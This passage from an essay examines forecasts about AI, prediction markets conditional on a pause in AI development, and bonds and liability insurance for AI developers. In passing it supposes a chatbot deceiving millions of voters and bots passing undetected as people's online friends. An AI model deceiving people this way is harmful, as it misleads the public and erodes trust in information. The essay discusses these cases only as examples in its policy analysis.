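All five are still open in December 2026. The one about AI's writing looks least likely to come true, because AI has improved a lot since 2023 and now beats elite debaters at changing people's minds. It still could, because he set AI a hard test. AI fails if there is any kind of post it can't imitate, including fiction, book reviews and analysis of scientific data, or if it makes false claims more often than he does. He will also judge the result, which leaves some room for argument.

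The forecasts about friends and Twitter accounts depend on what his readers notice. A reader whose best online friend is an undetected bot will answer "no" to the survey, so the most successful deceptions would count in his favour. His readers are also unusually interested in AI and may be better than most people at spotting it. The forecasts are about how common bots will be, not how many people will believe something false because of them, so he could get all five right even if propaganda had damaged public knowledge in other ways.

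One correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgement. One forecaster might give an event a 95% chance and another 50%. If the event happens, that outcome was only 1.9 times as likely on the first forecaster's view as on the second's. If it doesn't happen, that outcome was ten times as likely on the second forecaster's view. A long record of forecasts is much more informative, and it would be useful if people on both sides of the argument about pausing AI published more forecasts.

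### Markets conditional on a pause

A pair of betting markets might show what a pause would do to trust in news, which a single bet on trust in 2030 doesn't. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed that voters choose which outcomes they want and that governments use betting markets to find the policies most likely to achieve them. In one market, people would trade contracts that pay £1 for every percentage point of trust in news in 2030, but only if a pause passes by the end of 2027. If it doesn't pass, everyone gets their money back. The other market would work the same way, except that its contracts would pay only if no pause passes by then. If the price were higher in the first market, traders would seem to expect a pause to increase trust.

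A pause is more likely to pass in some circumstances than in others, and those circumstances also affect trust. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a scandal in which a chatbot deceives millions of voters, and a pause would raise trust by one point with or without the scandal.

| | Probability | Chance that a pause passes | Trust with a pause | Trust without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 20% | 80% | 31% | 30% |
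| No scandal | 80% | 10% | 39% | 38% |

A scandal occurs in two-thirds of the cases where a pause passes and about one in 20 where it doesn't. Well-informed traders would therefore expect trust of 33.7% if a pause passes and 37.6% if it doesn't. A minister who compared the two prices would conclude that a pause reduces trust by four points, when it actually increases trust by one.

Separate markets for worlds with and without a scandal would solve this problem, but the organisers would have to think of every other circumstance that might affect both trust and the vote. It would be more reliable to let a lottery decide whether the pause happens. The decision would then be random, so traders wouldn't have to consider the reasons for it. A city might choose between two bus timetables this way, but it is hard to imagine a parliament setting AI policy by lottery.

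The possibility of extinction distorts these markets further. Nobody can collect on a contract after everyone has died, so traders would set prices based only on outcomes in which people survive. If going ahead without a pause had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making everyone rich, prices in a market for future incomes would reflect only the wealth, and going ahead would look very good.

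Even a simple market on whether a pause will pass could mislead. Suppose a trader thinks a pause has a 30% chance of passing, and that without one she has a 50% chance of dying before she can spend any winnings. Money is worth more to her if the pause passes, so she should pay up to 46p for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. Anyone who took that price as her estimate of the probability would overstate it by 16 percentage points.

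### Making developers put up the money

People who worry about a technology are usually the ones challenged to bet, but governments could challenge its developers instead. In 1990 the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that a company planning a project with uncertain environmental effects should first deposit a bond as large as the best current estimate of the worst damage. The company would get the money back if it could show that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. Otherwise, the money would pay for the damage.

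A developer who thinks that the harm from a new model is purely speculative should expect to get its bond back. Suppose the bond is £500 million, and tying up the money costs the developer 5% a year, or £25 million. If £10 million of research could show that the worst case was only £200 million, the developer would have a good reason to do it, because a bond of that size would save £15 million a year.

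Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that AI developers should be liable for some of the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care, and that the law should require them to carry insurance. An insurer that estimates a 1% yearly chance of a £1 billion claim has to charge at least £10 million a year to break even. The premium is a published estimate of the risk, backed by the insurer's money, so the insurer has good reason to inspect the model before setting it. But if no insurer will cover a model at any price, compulsory insurance in effect lets insurers, rather than legislators, ban that model.

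No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so ordinary liability does little to discourage one. Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a company's release of a model carries a one-in-10,000 risk of a £1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of £100 million, and a one-in-ten chance of a lesser accident that reveals the danger. If the court would charge an extra £1 billion after the lesser accident, the company's expected payment before release is also £100 million, which matches the risk it is creating. This works only if the accident comes before the disaster and the court can estimate a probability that experts dispute.

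Like other forms of liability, bonds and insurance work much better for fraud and faulty advice than for a general loss of trust. A bond that the developer forfeited "if AI damages public knowledge" would have all the faults of Ann and Ben's bet, with hundreds of millions of pounds at stake and lawyers on both sides. It might also lead companies to train their chatbots to avoid every controversial subject. A bond could never compensate anyone for extinction, but the expense of depositing it could make developers more cautious beforehand.

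Paying for a risk is also different from having the right to impose it. Caplan and Yudkowsky risked their own money on terms they both accepted. A company that trains a dangerous model puts other people at risk, most of whom haven't agreed to it, and posting a large bond doesn't change that. Suppose two ministers both think a new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, but only one would allow the company to train it. They have nothing to bet on, because they agree about the probability, and no result in 2030 could show which of them was right about whether the company may impose that risk on others.
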